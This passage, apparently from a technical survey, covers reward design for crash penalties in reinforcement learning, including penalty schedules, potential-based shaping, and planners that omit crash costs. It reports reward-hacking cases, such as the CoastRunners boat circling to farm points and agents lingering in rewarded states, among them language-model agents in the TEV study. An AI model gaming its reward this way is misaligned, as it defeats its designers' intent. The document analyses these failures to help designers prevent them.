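| Normalise value targets and convert predictions back | Yes |
| Divide rewards by a running scale | Yes, if the scale has settled and no reward reaches a clip limit |
| Subtract a constant from every reward | Only if the agent can't affect the episode's length, or the task never ends and is discounted |
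| Clip rewards | Not in general |
| Change the discount factor | Not in general |
| Change the time step | Approximately, if the dense rewards and discount factor change with it |

### Raising the penalty gradually

To get an untrained agent moving, the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value. Knox and colleagues want the true reward left unchanged, but they accept this schedule because they treat the reduction in the penalty as a temporary shaping reward. Once the reduction is gone, the true reward again determines the best policy.

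The break-even formula can help a designer decide how fast to raise the penalty. On the 100-step drive, driving beats parking while the penalty is below 100/p − 50, where p is the crash rate. That limit is about 117 for a vehicle that crashes on 60% of trips, 283 at 30% and 950 at 10%. A designer aiming for a penalty of 1,000 could start at 100 and raise it as the measured crash rate falls. Starting below 50 would get the vehicle moving, but a halfway crash would then score higher than parking.

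*Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) follows this approach, starting the collision penalty at zero and raising it gradually during training. The drawback is that the value network must fit noisy targets as the penalty changes. An algorithm that learns from stored experience can avoid mixing old and new penalties by applying the current one each time it draws a sample, as Bonyadi and colleagues suggest for their method.

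Researchers on walking robots schedule movement penalties for a similar reason. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, heavy penalties on joint torque and speed made the robot stand still, while light ones produced unnatural movement. The researchers therefore multiplied these penalties by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose towards 1, raising it to the power 0.997 at each update. The factor passes 0.5 after about 184 updates and 0.9 after about 811. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the same problem by increasing the factor linearly from 0 to 1.

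A reward schedule can also teach a habit that is hard to undo. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents first with a simple penalty for speeding and then to save energy. Agents that had to cross a circle learned to navigate quickly and stayed successful after the switch. But agents that had to avoid a car first learned to dash in front of it and then had trouble changing to the more efficient behaviour, so training didn't reach the best policy even though the final reward was the intended one.

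Not every penalty needs to be introduced gradually. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a robot hand learned faster with a fingertip collision penalty from the beginning, although it reached the same final performance without the penalty after about two million episodes. The penalty discouraged the hand from pushing its fingers into the simulated piano, so the hand learned a useful technique early.

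Results from optimisation problems without crashes are also mixed. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared a growing penalty with four fixed ones between 1 and 1,000 on two design problems. Small penalties failed to enforce the constraints, and large ones slowed progress on the objective. In *MOON-RL* (2026), changing the range of the penalty schedule made little difference on the problem tested.

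Changing the dense rewards during training also changes their ratio to the terminal penalty. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) penalizes energy use only in the last phase of training, after the vehicle has learned to follow a path. The terminal penalty for failed episodes stays at 5 throughout, but the weight on progress falls from 1.0 to 0.5 from the first phase to the second, so the penalty doubles relative to progress alone.

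### Other ways to keep a beginner moving

Some driving researchers vary the penalty between agents instead of changing it over time. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) draw a weight C between 0 and 1 for each agent and set the penalty for a collision at v metres per second to C(1 + 0.1v). Reaching a waypoint gives a reward of 0.25, so at C = 0.5 and 10 m/s a collision cancels the reward from four waypoints. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) likewise randomises reward weights in training and fixes them when the trained policy drives. Agents with low penalties have reason to keep driving, and what they learn may help agents with high penalties because all of them share one policy.

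Another option is to keep the penalty small permanently. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the dense reward that had left their cars stationary with one that gives up to 100 for completing the route, and ends the episode and subtracts 1 at a collision. They kept the penalty small to avoid punishing early attempts to drive. With this reward, the larger mini-batch raised the driving score from 21 to 38. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes removing vehicles when they collide, without a penalty, to stop the value function from becoming too pessimistic. Both designs make it easier to start driving, but a crash halfway along Jaeger and colleagues' route returns 49, compared with 0 for staying parked, so they suit training in a simulator better than deciding whether a real car should set out.

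Training can use the full penalty from the beginning if the starting policy is already competent. A vehicle that crashes on only 5% of trips has an expected return of 47.5 with a penalty of 1,000, so it gains nothing by parking. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent some of this advantage by restarting episodes along a reference path that reaches the goal. The agent also imitates its best collision-free episodes, though imitation can hold it back once it can do better than them. The method also raises the penalty during training, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes.

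Even the choice of what the policy controls can give it some competence at the start. The walking robot's policy set target positions for the joints, so the robot could stand before the policy had learned anything. If the policy had set torques instead, the robot would have fallen many times at first.

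## Can shaping rewards guide learning without competing with the penalty?

Shaping rewards can help an untrained agent start learning, but they count towards the return like any other reward, so they can also change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding the agent when its situation improves and taking the reward back when it worsens. The designer must also make a crash cancel all the shaping reward the agent has accumulated, so that the crash penalty keeps its full effect.

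### Agents that go in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A circle with a radius of 30 metres takes a bicycle 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then 60 metres further away. If the agent earns 1 for each metre towards the goal and loses nothing for riding back, it earns 60 per lap.

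The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, while repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats.

### The formula and its proof

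Ng and colleagues start from a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number for how promising it is. A move from state s to state s′ then adds this shaping reward to the ordinary one:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is the distance covered and there is no discounting. Each step forward adds 1 to the shaping reward, and each step back subtracts 1. A lap that ends where it began adds a total of 0.

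Over an episode of N steps, almost all the potentials cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), for example, and the second step, discounted once, subtracts γΦ(s₁). The discounted sum of all the shaping rewards is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. In a discounted task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

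The proof by Ng and colleagues reaches the same result one action at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

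This is the equation for the optimal values of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Values under any other policy also fall by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is just as close to optimal for the original one. Ng and colleagues also show that no other kind of shaping reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

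### Why the potential must be zero when the episode ends

If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) stays in the return. The agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so this term can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards for reaching them from a state with zero potential are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent chooses the terminal state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

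Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. The last shaping reward is then minus the potential of the state before it, which cancels the agent's accumulated gains. Setting the last shaping reward itself to zero, as Grześ had proposed earlier, doesn't solve the problem because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the return.

The zero terminal potential also determines when a designer can safely add a constant c to every reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c at every step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ). If the terminal potential is zero, the last step must add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step must therefore rise to 100 on the last step, which is the discounted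 total for that step and all the later ones the agent avoids by ending the episode.

### Progress as a potential on the 100-step drive

The original reward of 1 per step on the 100-step drive equals the change in a potential that counts the steps driven. But the potential did not return to zero at the end, so a vehicle that crashed halfway kept a reward of 50. With a terminal potential of zero, the vehicle collects 49 before the crash, then loses 49 plus the penalty C on the crash step, for a return of −C.

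Arriving also ends the episode, so a vehicle that completes the route loses its progress reward too. Its return is then 0, the same as for parking, so the designer must add a separate reward for arriving, which is 100 in the last column.

| | Original reward | Terminal potential of zero | Zero potential and 100 for arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the route | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Crash halfway | 50 − C | −C | −C |
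| Drive halfway, then pull over | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any positive penalty now makes crashing worse than parking, wherever the crash happens. The break-even crash probability becomes 100/(100 + C), so at C = 200 it falls from 40% to 33%.

This suits the delivery firm, which values only finished journeys. For the road-survey firm, progress is part of the true reward, so the vehicle should keep the 50.

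The cancellation is easy to break in code. If training discounts at γ = 0.99 but the shaping reward is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a vehicle that crashes at step 50 collects 38.9 in discounted progress rewards and loses only 29.9 of it at the crash. The crash penalty C must then exceed about 15 to make parking better than crashing. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 does more damage, because it cuts the final deduction from 49 + C to 1 and leaves the crashed vehicle with an undiscounted total of 48.

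Grześ requires a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is correct when the program treats the limit as a real ending. If the program adds the estimated value of the last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for artificial limits, the potential should keep its usual value. The estimate comes from the shaped task, so it is already lower by Φ(s_N), which cancels the potential added by the final shaping reward.

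### Rewards that treat a means as an end

Rewarding an agent for being in a promising state, instead of for moving to a better one, gives it a reason to stay there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out in a task with three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

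With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer gives the instrumental state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there forever then earns 5 per step, while one that keeps returning to the goal earns only about 1.03, so staying is the best policy. Under the true reward, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst average possible in this task.

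Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that mix the true reward with the value function. However small the share of the value function, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, the best policy under the mixed reward earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough. They identify two conditions behind the result:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
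- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own rewards are well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real reward functions. But designers write rewards with a similar flaw. For example, Özkaya and Gauger rewarded the car for every step it spent in the parking lane.

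The same mistake can arise when an agent learns its reward from people's choices. People often choose an option for what it will lead to later, but common methods model each choice as depending only on the rewards within the clips being compared. Marklund and colleagues prove that such a method can learn the value function as the reward when the data are unlimited and each comparison is between single moves.

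The value function does not cause this harm when it is used as a potential. An agent that stays in the instrumental state leaves the potential unchanged, so without discounting it earns no shaping reward. Ng and colleagues recommend an estimate of the optimal value function as the potential, because a perfect estimate would make the optimal value of every state in the shaped task zero, which would make learning easy.

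Agents can also pursue exploration bonuses at the expense of the task. An agent rewarded for finding things it can't predict, for example, may keep watching a screen of random images. These bonuses often depend on the agent's whole history, so the original formula does not cover them. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) extends the formula to many such bonuses. In two small grid worlds, converting the bonuses this way stopped agents from settling on a worse policy to collect them.

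### The best policy may still be hard to learn

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one with the potential added to its initial action values. The benefit of shaping therefore depends on those initial values.

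Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal value function as the potential. Every optimal action then had a shaped reward of zero, and every other action had a negative shaped reward. An agent whose initial value estimates were all 0 learned quickly. An agent that started with estimates of 1 or −1 had not settled on the best route after 100,000 steps. High estimates make the agent try every action, perhaps many times, while low ones make it repeat whichever poor action it tried first.

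The shaping reward on the final step can also mislead an agent early in training. If the potential is positive, a crash takes away the agent's shaping gains on top of the penalty. If it is negative, the potential's return to zero adds a reward. Suppose the potential on the 100-step drive is minus the distance remaining. A crash on the first step then earns 100 − C, so with C = 60 the agent gets a reward of 40 for crashing. Over a full undiscounted episode, shaping adds the same 100 to every policy, but an agent that has seen only a few crashes has not learned this yet.

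The same effect may occur in Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. Müller and Kudenko added a shaping reward for keeping the pole upright and shifted its potential by different constants. Agents scored close to zero when the shift raised the reward at each ordinary step. At the discount factor of 0.99 they used, lowering the potential by 100 raises the reward by 1 per step, but it also adds 100 to the reward for a fall. Agents trained with no shift, or with a shift in the other direction, learned faster than agents without shaping.

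In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, adding 1 to the reward at each step worked best, which cancelled the task's usual reward of −1 per step. Unless time runs out, an episode in Mountain Car ends in success. A shift that helps in such a task can be harmful in one where the episode ends in a crash.

Discounting can make the shaping reward for progress negative. If the potential is the number of steps covered, k, and γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for the next step is 0.99(k + 1) − k. This is 0.99 at the start, 0 after 99 steps and negative beyond that, so the second half of a 200-step route would bring negative shaping rewards. Driving on still gives a higher reward than stopping, but a learner whose initial estimates are zero may move away from correct actions. Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially to avoid this.

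### Planners with a short horizon

A planner that predicts only N steps adds up N shaping rewards, so γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the total if the episode hasn't ended by then. The planner therefore ranks plans as if it had used Φ as its end-of-horizon value. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, also identify a bias from finite horizons when agents learn with potential-based shaping.

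The leftover potential can be useful. On a clear 100-step road with a reward only for arriving, a planner with a 10-step horizon scores driving and parking at the start equally. With distance covered as the potential, driving earns 10 and parking earns 0. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues add potentials to improve planning without lengthening the horizon. Their planner can't fully observe the state, so they define the potential over its beliefs about the state.

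A poor potential can also make a short-sighted planner crash. Suppose the vehicle has covered 45 steps, a tree blocks the road at step 50, and C is 40. The planner looks 10 steps ahead without discounting, and it can either stop after step 49 or hit the tree. Its code correctly sets the potential to zero after a crash.

| | Stop after step 49 | Hit the tree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | −40 | stop |
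| Potential is the distance covered | 4 | −85 | stop |
| Potential is minus the distance remaining | 4 | 15 | crash |

With the negative potential, the crash raises the potential from −55 to 0, while the stopped vehicle still has a potential of −51 at the horizon, so the penalty would have to exceed 51 to make stopping better than crashing. Over a full episode, the stopped vehicle's potential would also return to zero, and crashing would be worse than stopping by exactly 40 under either potential.

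Setting the potential to zero at the horizon as well would restore this difference of 40, but it would also remove the guidance that makes the vehicle drive on a clear road. A more accurate potential keeps both the difference and the guidance, because the value of a stopped vehicle on a blocked road is 0, not −51. If the planner already has a good end-of-horizon value for the original reward, the designer should subtract Φ from that value to cancel the leftover potential.

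### Keeping the terminal potential on purpose

Sometimes a designer wants to reward partial progress even though this changes the objective. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged database. After every turn, a program compared the agent's files with known correct intermediate results and computed a potential between 0 and 1. An agent's total reward was 0.25 times the potential of its last state, plus 1 if it passed the final check.

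Hu and colleagues' training method compares several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences in reward. If every attempt fails and failure always earns 0, there are no differences to learn from. With groups of eight attempts, an agent that passes 5% of the time fails every attempt in 66% of groups. Setting the final potential to zero would give all failed attempts the same total reward, so Hu and colleagues did not do this. In 24 groups of eight attempts at a database task, no attempt earned the reward for passing, but the final potentials differed within every group.

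A passing attempt always earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so a failure never scores higher than a pass. But a policy that passes less often can still have a higher average reward. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and nearly finishes whenever it fails, earning about 0.25, while another passes 25% of the time and earns nothing when it fails. Their average rewards are about 0.35 and 0.31, so training would favour the first. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

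The control was the same 9-billion-parameter model, trained on the same tasks with only the reward for passing. On a separate set of 18 tasks, the control's average score was 0.25, no better than before training, while the shaped model scored 0.29. Given five attempts per task, the shaped model fully solved two tasks and the control solved one. These differences are small, and the two runs also differed in how they credited individual turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the terminal potential. But the results show no sign that rewarding partial progress reduced the pass rate.

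In another version, the agent received the potential itself as a reward at every turn, instead of the change in potential. Its average score was also 0.29, but more attempts ran out of space before the agent submitted its work. Hu and colleagues attribute this to repeated rewards for staying in high-potential states.

These tasks have no crash penalty that the kept potential could offset. On the 100-step drive, which has a crash penalty C, a vehicle that kept a quarter of its progress reward would earn a return of 12.5 − C if it crashed at step 50 and almost 25 − C if it crashed near the end. The designer would then need to set C to at least 25 to rank parking above every possible crash.

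## What happens when a planner leaves the cost of crashing out of its reward model?

A planner chooses actions by its own estimate of their consequences. If that estimate leaves out the crash penalty, the planner may drive into an obstacle it has located correctly, no matter how large that penalty is in the environment's reward.

### How a planner scores a plan

A model predictive control planner ranks candidate action sequences by summing the scores its internal reward model gives to the predicted steps, usually with an end-of-horizon value. It executes only the first action of the best sequence before planning again.

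The environment's reward arrives after the vehicle has acted, so it can affect only later choices, and only if the designer uses it to train or update the planner's models. If the designer raises the environment's crash penalty from 100 to 10,000 but leaves the old formula in the planner, the vehicle drives exactly as before and only its measured return changes.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) uses this dependence to divide a planner's failure rate into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve if its plans depended only on the costs that a given model assigns to the candidates. Search error is the rest of the actual planner's failure rate.

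*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of failure. In a block-pushing task, the model gave a known solution a cost of 0.091, but the best of the planner's 900 recorded candidates had a cost of 0.33, so the search had missed a plan that the model would have ranked higher. In a door-opening task, the model gave the planner's action a lower cost than a known solution and predicted that the door would open, but the door stayed half open.

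Leaving out the penalty for crashing causes a scoring failure like the one in the door example. If the reward model scores a crash above braking, a more thorough search makes the planner more likely to choose the crash.

### Four ways to leave out a crash

The cost of a crash can be absent from a plan's score for four reasons:

- The penalty is missing. The internal reward model scores progress, for example, but has no term for collisions.
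- Termination is missing. The planner keeps adding predicted rewards after the crash, as if the vehicle were still driving.
- The prediction is wrong. The penalty was in a learned model's training data or is in the scoring formula, but the model fails to predict the crash or its cost.
- The crash is beyond the planning horizon, so the planner never scores it.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a missing penalty from a wrong prediction because they need different repairs. Making the planner's road model more accurate does not add a missing crash penalty, and increasing the penalty does not help if the road model predicts no crash.

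### An obstacle eight steps ahead

Suppose a planner has a horizon of 10 steps and an obstacle lies 8 steps ahead. Driving on earns a reward of 1 per step, up to and including the step when the vehicle crashes. Braking avoids the obstacle and earns 0.5 per step, or 5 in all. The planner doesn't discount rewards or add a value for the state at the end of the horizon.

The table gives the score for driving on at three distances from the obstacle. Braking scores 5 in every case.

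| What the internal reward model includes | 8 steps away | 4 steps away | 1 step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and termination | 8 − C | 4 − C | 1 − C |
| Termination only | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Penalty only | 10 − C | 10 − C | 10 − C |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without a crash penalty, driving on scores 8 and braking scores 5, so the planner drives on. With both termination and a crash penalty C, it brakes at 8 steps if C is above 3.

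Replanning may still prevent the crash if the model predicts that a crash ends the episode. The score for driving on falls as the obstacle gets closer, because the crash cuts off more of the predicted reward. Braking scores higher once the obstacle is fewer than 5 steps away, which is soon enough for a vehicle that needs 3 steps to stop but too late for one that needs 6.

A planner can also consider driving for a few more steps and braking later, but this does not change the result. At the last moment when braking can still prevent a crash, braking earns 5 points and driving on earns one point for each step left before the crash. The planner therefore brakes only if the vehicle can stop in fewer than 5 steps. Without a crash penalty, it may seem safe in slow traffic but crash at higher speeds, where stopping takes longer.

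Without the penalty or termination, continuing to drive scores 10 at any distance from the obstacle, even one step. Replanning never makes the vehicle brake, because the planner predicts the same rewards as if the obstacle were not there.

If the model includes the crash penalty C but omits termination, C must exceed 5 instead of 3 for the planner to brake. The difference grows with the horizon. At 20 steps, braking scores 10 and driving on scores 20 − C, so C must exceed 10. With termination included, driving on would score 8 − C, and braking would be better even without a penalty.

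An end-of-horizon value can also deter crashes, but only if the planner withholds it from plans that crash. Suppose the vehicle can expect another 20 points after the horizon. If the planner's model ends the episode at a crash, braking scores 25 and driving on scores 8 − C. If the model doesn't end the episode, the planner adds the 20 points to both plans, and driving on still leads by 5 when the crash penalty is also missing.

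### When every step costs 1

If each step gives a reward of −1 instead of a positive one, a planner whose reward model omits only the crash penalty prefers to crash. Braking gives a total of −10 over the horizon, while hitting an obstacle 8 steps ahead gives −8 because the crash ends the episode. The gap widens as the planner replans closer to the obstacle. At one step away, crashing gives −1 and braking still gives −10, so the penalty would have to exceed 9 to make braking better.

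If the model also leaves out the fact that a crash ends the episode, the planner no longer has an incentive to crash. It predicts 10 steps of per-step penalties whether it crashes or brakes, so any positive crash penalty would make braking better. Arrival must still end the predicted per-step penalties, or the planner gains nothing by arriving.

A planner that doesn't account for crashes ending the episode can therefore behave well under a time penalty but recklessly under a reward for progress. A designer who replaces the time penalty with a progress reward, perhaps to stop an agent from crashing early, may expose this existing fault.

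### When the crash is beyond the horizon

If the obstacle is 12 steps away, a 10-step planner scores driving on at 10 and braking at 5, however large the crash penalty C is. The crash enters the plan only when the obstacle is 10 steps away. If C is above 5, the planner then brakes, which is soon enough for a vehicle that can stop within 10 steps, but one that needs 11 is already in an irrecoverable state.

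The simulated truck that kept colliding when it planned only one step ahead had this problem. A planner's horizon must cover the time from the last chance to avoid a crash to the crash itself, or its end-of-horizon value must account for the danger.

When the model is learned, errors can build up over a longer horizon because the model uses each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that planning with a lower discount factor (γ) can improve real performance when the model is inaccurate, because the planner relies less on distant predictions. But lowering γ also shrinks the penalty for a late crash, so a designer who does this to cope with a poor model may again keep the planner from taking the crash into account.

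### Planners that score a crash but never predict it

Driving world models generate video of what a car's camera would see if the car followed a given path. A planner can score the video for collisions, progress and comfort. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that these models learn from recordings in which nearly every dangerous moment ends safely, so they predict safe endings even when a crash is imminent.

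The researchers tested this on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision. They gave each model the view shortly before the collision and the path the car took next, but no information about how other road users would move. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9 and 12 of the scenes, respectively, when started half a second before impact. In many of the other scenes, the simulated car slowed or stopped instead of following the given path, or the gap between it and the other vehicle stopped shrinking. Sometimes the other vehicle disappeared.

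A new model, trained on ordinary driving and on accident videos, generated the collision in 86 scenes. It also generated false collisions in 8% of the safe clips from the accident collection, compared with 2% for each of the older models. On a standard set of ordinary driving clips, no model's false collision rate exceeded 1%.

The difference affected which action the planner chose. In six trials, a research van approached a pedestrian dummy that crossed its path. The planner chose between driving on and braking, using the same reward function with either Vista or the new model. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the planner chose to brake at every decision point with the new model but at only 30% of them with Vista. Before the crossing, it correctly drove on every time with Vista and 90% of the time with the new model. The other three times, it braked just before the dummy moved.

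The reward function already lowered a plan's score for a predicted collision, so a heavier penalty would not have helped in scenes where Vista predicted none. The tests do not show how much of the gain came from the accident videos. The new model also used a training loss that gave extra weight to other road users, and it had trained on other footage from the same accident collection. But familiarity with the footage cannot by itself explain a rate of 86% in crash scenes and 8% in safe ones.

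#### Fireballs that never come

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a game based on *Doom*. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. The model predicted each new frame and whether the agent had died, so it did include termination.

The model's temperature setting controlled how random its predictions were. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 a random agent survived. At a temperature of 1.15, the predicted game was harder, and the agent averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

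The program also ended an imagined episode only when the predicted chance of death in a frame was above 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than ending episodes at random with the predicted probability, but it can hide danger. An agent with a 20% chance of dying in each of five frames has only a 33% chance of surviving all five, yet under this rule it always survives.

#### Why planners find the errors

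A planner is more likely to select a plan whose danger the model has missed than one whose danger it has predicted. Suppose a planner considers 100 plans that would all end in a crash, and the model has an independent 1% chance of missing each crash. The model then has a 63% chance of missing at least one. In the obstacle example, a plan whose crash the model missed would score 10, more than any plan that brakes. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plan the planner selects. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the model's estimates of uncertainty.

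Arumugam and colleagues saw a related effect in *Lunar Lander*. They trained a model on 40,000 episodes, then optimised policy networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units inside it. Larger networks scored higher in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the real environment. They did not report crashes separately, so some of the decline may have come from poor landings or wasted fuel.

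### Training with and without the penalty

Thomas and colleagues ran the clearest test of leaving out only the crash penalty. Their bound gives the penalty needed to make safe actions optimal, and their learning algorithm uses it to set the penalty from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They compared this algorithm with the same algorithm at zero penalty. In both versions, a failure ended the episode.

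The model is used only to train a policy, which then acts without the model or any search for plans. The algorithm starts from states the robot has visited, predicts 10 steps ahead under the current policy, and uses the predicted steps to improve the policy and its value estimates. About 90% of the samples in each update come from the model. If the predicted rewards leave something out, the policy is trained with the same omission, and replanning cannot correct it on the road.

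The tests used four simulated robots: Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and a running robot called Cheetah. The first three failed by falling over, and Cheetah failed if its head touched the ground. All four earned rewards for moving forward, minus a small amount for effort. The researchers removed the usual alive bonuses so that the task reward would not already discourage falling. A third version of the algorithm restored the bonus but had no crash penalty. The bonus is a weak deterrent early in training, because the robot would soon fall and lose it anyway.

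Thomas and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and plotted return against the total number of failures during training. The version without a penalty learned about as efficiently as the penalised version but failed more often. The penalised version also earned returns similar to or higher than those of four safety methods that did not learn a model, with a fraction of the failures. The comparison between the two versions is more informative because both used the same model and learning method. Thomas and colleagues present the results as curves and do not discuss the alive bonus separately in the text, so the paper offers little guidance on whether a bonus can replace a penalty.

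In another test, the penalty was set by hand instead of calculated. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer failures but slower gains in reward.

These experiments show that leaving out the penalty can matter even when the model includes termination. They don't test whether a model can learn the penalty, because the designer supplied a function that identified failure states and the algorithm assigned them the penalty directly. They also don't show how often a planner that searches at decision time would crash. Thomas and colleagues avoided that kind of planner because it requires heavy computation on the robot and may miss rewards beyond its short horizon.

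### Rewards that a learned model misses

A reward model learned from experience may miss rare events altogether. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found this in DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy on imagined experience. One test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that gives a reward of 1 the first time a player completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water. DreamerV3's reward model missed most of these rewards, although the game is deterministic and, according to the paper, fully observable.

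They suggest squared error, the usual training loss, favours predicting zero. If a reward of 1 arrives at step 50 and the model predicts it at step 51, the model is wrong by 1 at both steps, for a total squared error of 2. If it predicts zero throughout, the total is 1. This is only part of the explanation, because a model that can't tell which of the two steps has the reward could predict 0.5 at each and reduce the total to 0.5.

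Their remedy is to spread each reward over neighbouring steps before training the reward model, so that a prediction a few steps early or late is penalised only slightly. For Crafter, they compared the models on the 19 achievements that the agents had reached at least once, and smoothing improved prediction for 15 of them. However, they counted a prediction as correct if it exceeded half the reward the model was trained to predict, which was an easier standard for the smoothed model. Their bell-shaped smoothing lowers a reward of 1 to a peak of about 0.13, so a prediction of 0.07 was enough, compared with 0.5 without smoothing.

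Better reward prediction did not always produce a better agent. Smoothing clearly helped in three robot tasks that combined dense rewards with large rewards for completing subtasks. In one of these, RoboDesk, the original agent learned the first subtask but then got stuck because its reward model did not reliably detect the second. But in Crafter, two of the three smoothing methods lowered the agent's score. Both spread rewards to earlier steps as well as later ones, so the model had to predict achievements before they happened, and it often predicted rewards that never came. A version that spread rewards only to later steps did better.

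The rarity of some rewards was only part of the problem. In RoboDesk, the researchers drew half of the training samples from sequences that contained a rare reward. The agent improved, but it learned more slowly than with smoothing. Enlarging the reward model had almost no effect.

Smoothing also helped TD-MPC, which plans at decision time, in a task where a robot hand turns a block. TD-MPC learns its value estimates from real rewards but uses a learned reward model to score the steps within its planning horizon. If that model misses a reward, it can therefore affect which actions TD-MPC chooses, even if the value estimates are sound.

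### Do rare penalties behave like rare rewards?

Squared error is calculated the same way for penalties and rewards, so Lee and colleagues' results give good reason to check whether a learned reward model predicts crashes. They do not show how often it will miss crashes, because the prediction test covered only Crafter's achievements and not its small penalties for lost health.

If the reward model misses a penalty, the planner may choose a plan that incurs it. An agent that is still learning can then learn from the crash, but one trained on a fixed set of recordings cannot correct the mistake this way. By contrast, if the model misses a reward, the planner has no reason to pursue it and may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

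As an agent learns to complete a task, it collects the task's reward more often, but as it learns to avoid crashes, it sees fewer of them. Its reward model then has fewer recent examples of crashes, the events it most needs to predict.

A large crash penalty can be easier or harder for a reward model to learn, depending on how rewards are scaled. With ordinary squared error, missing a penalty of 1,000 produces a million times the error of missing a reward of 1, so the model is less likely to leave it out. But DreamerV3 compresses rewards with a logarithm to handle tasks of different scales, and Lee and colleagues did the same when they tested other losses. Suppose 10% of a set of similar steps end in a crash, and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest. If the penalty is 1,000, the correct average is 100. A model that minimises squared error on the compressed values predicts the average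 logarithm, which converts back to a penalty of only about 1. For a reward of 1, it predicts 0.07 instead of 0.1, a much smaller error.

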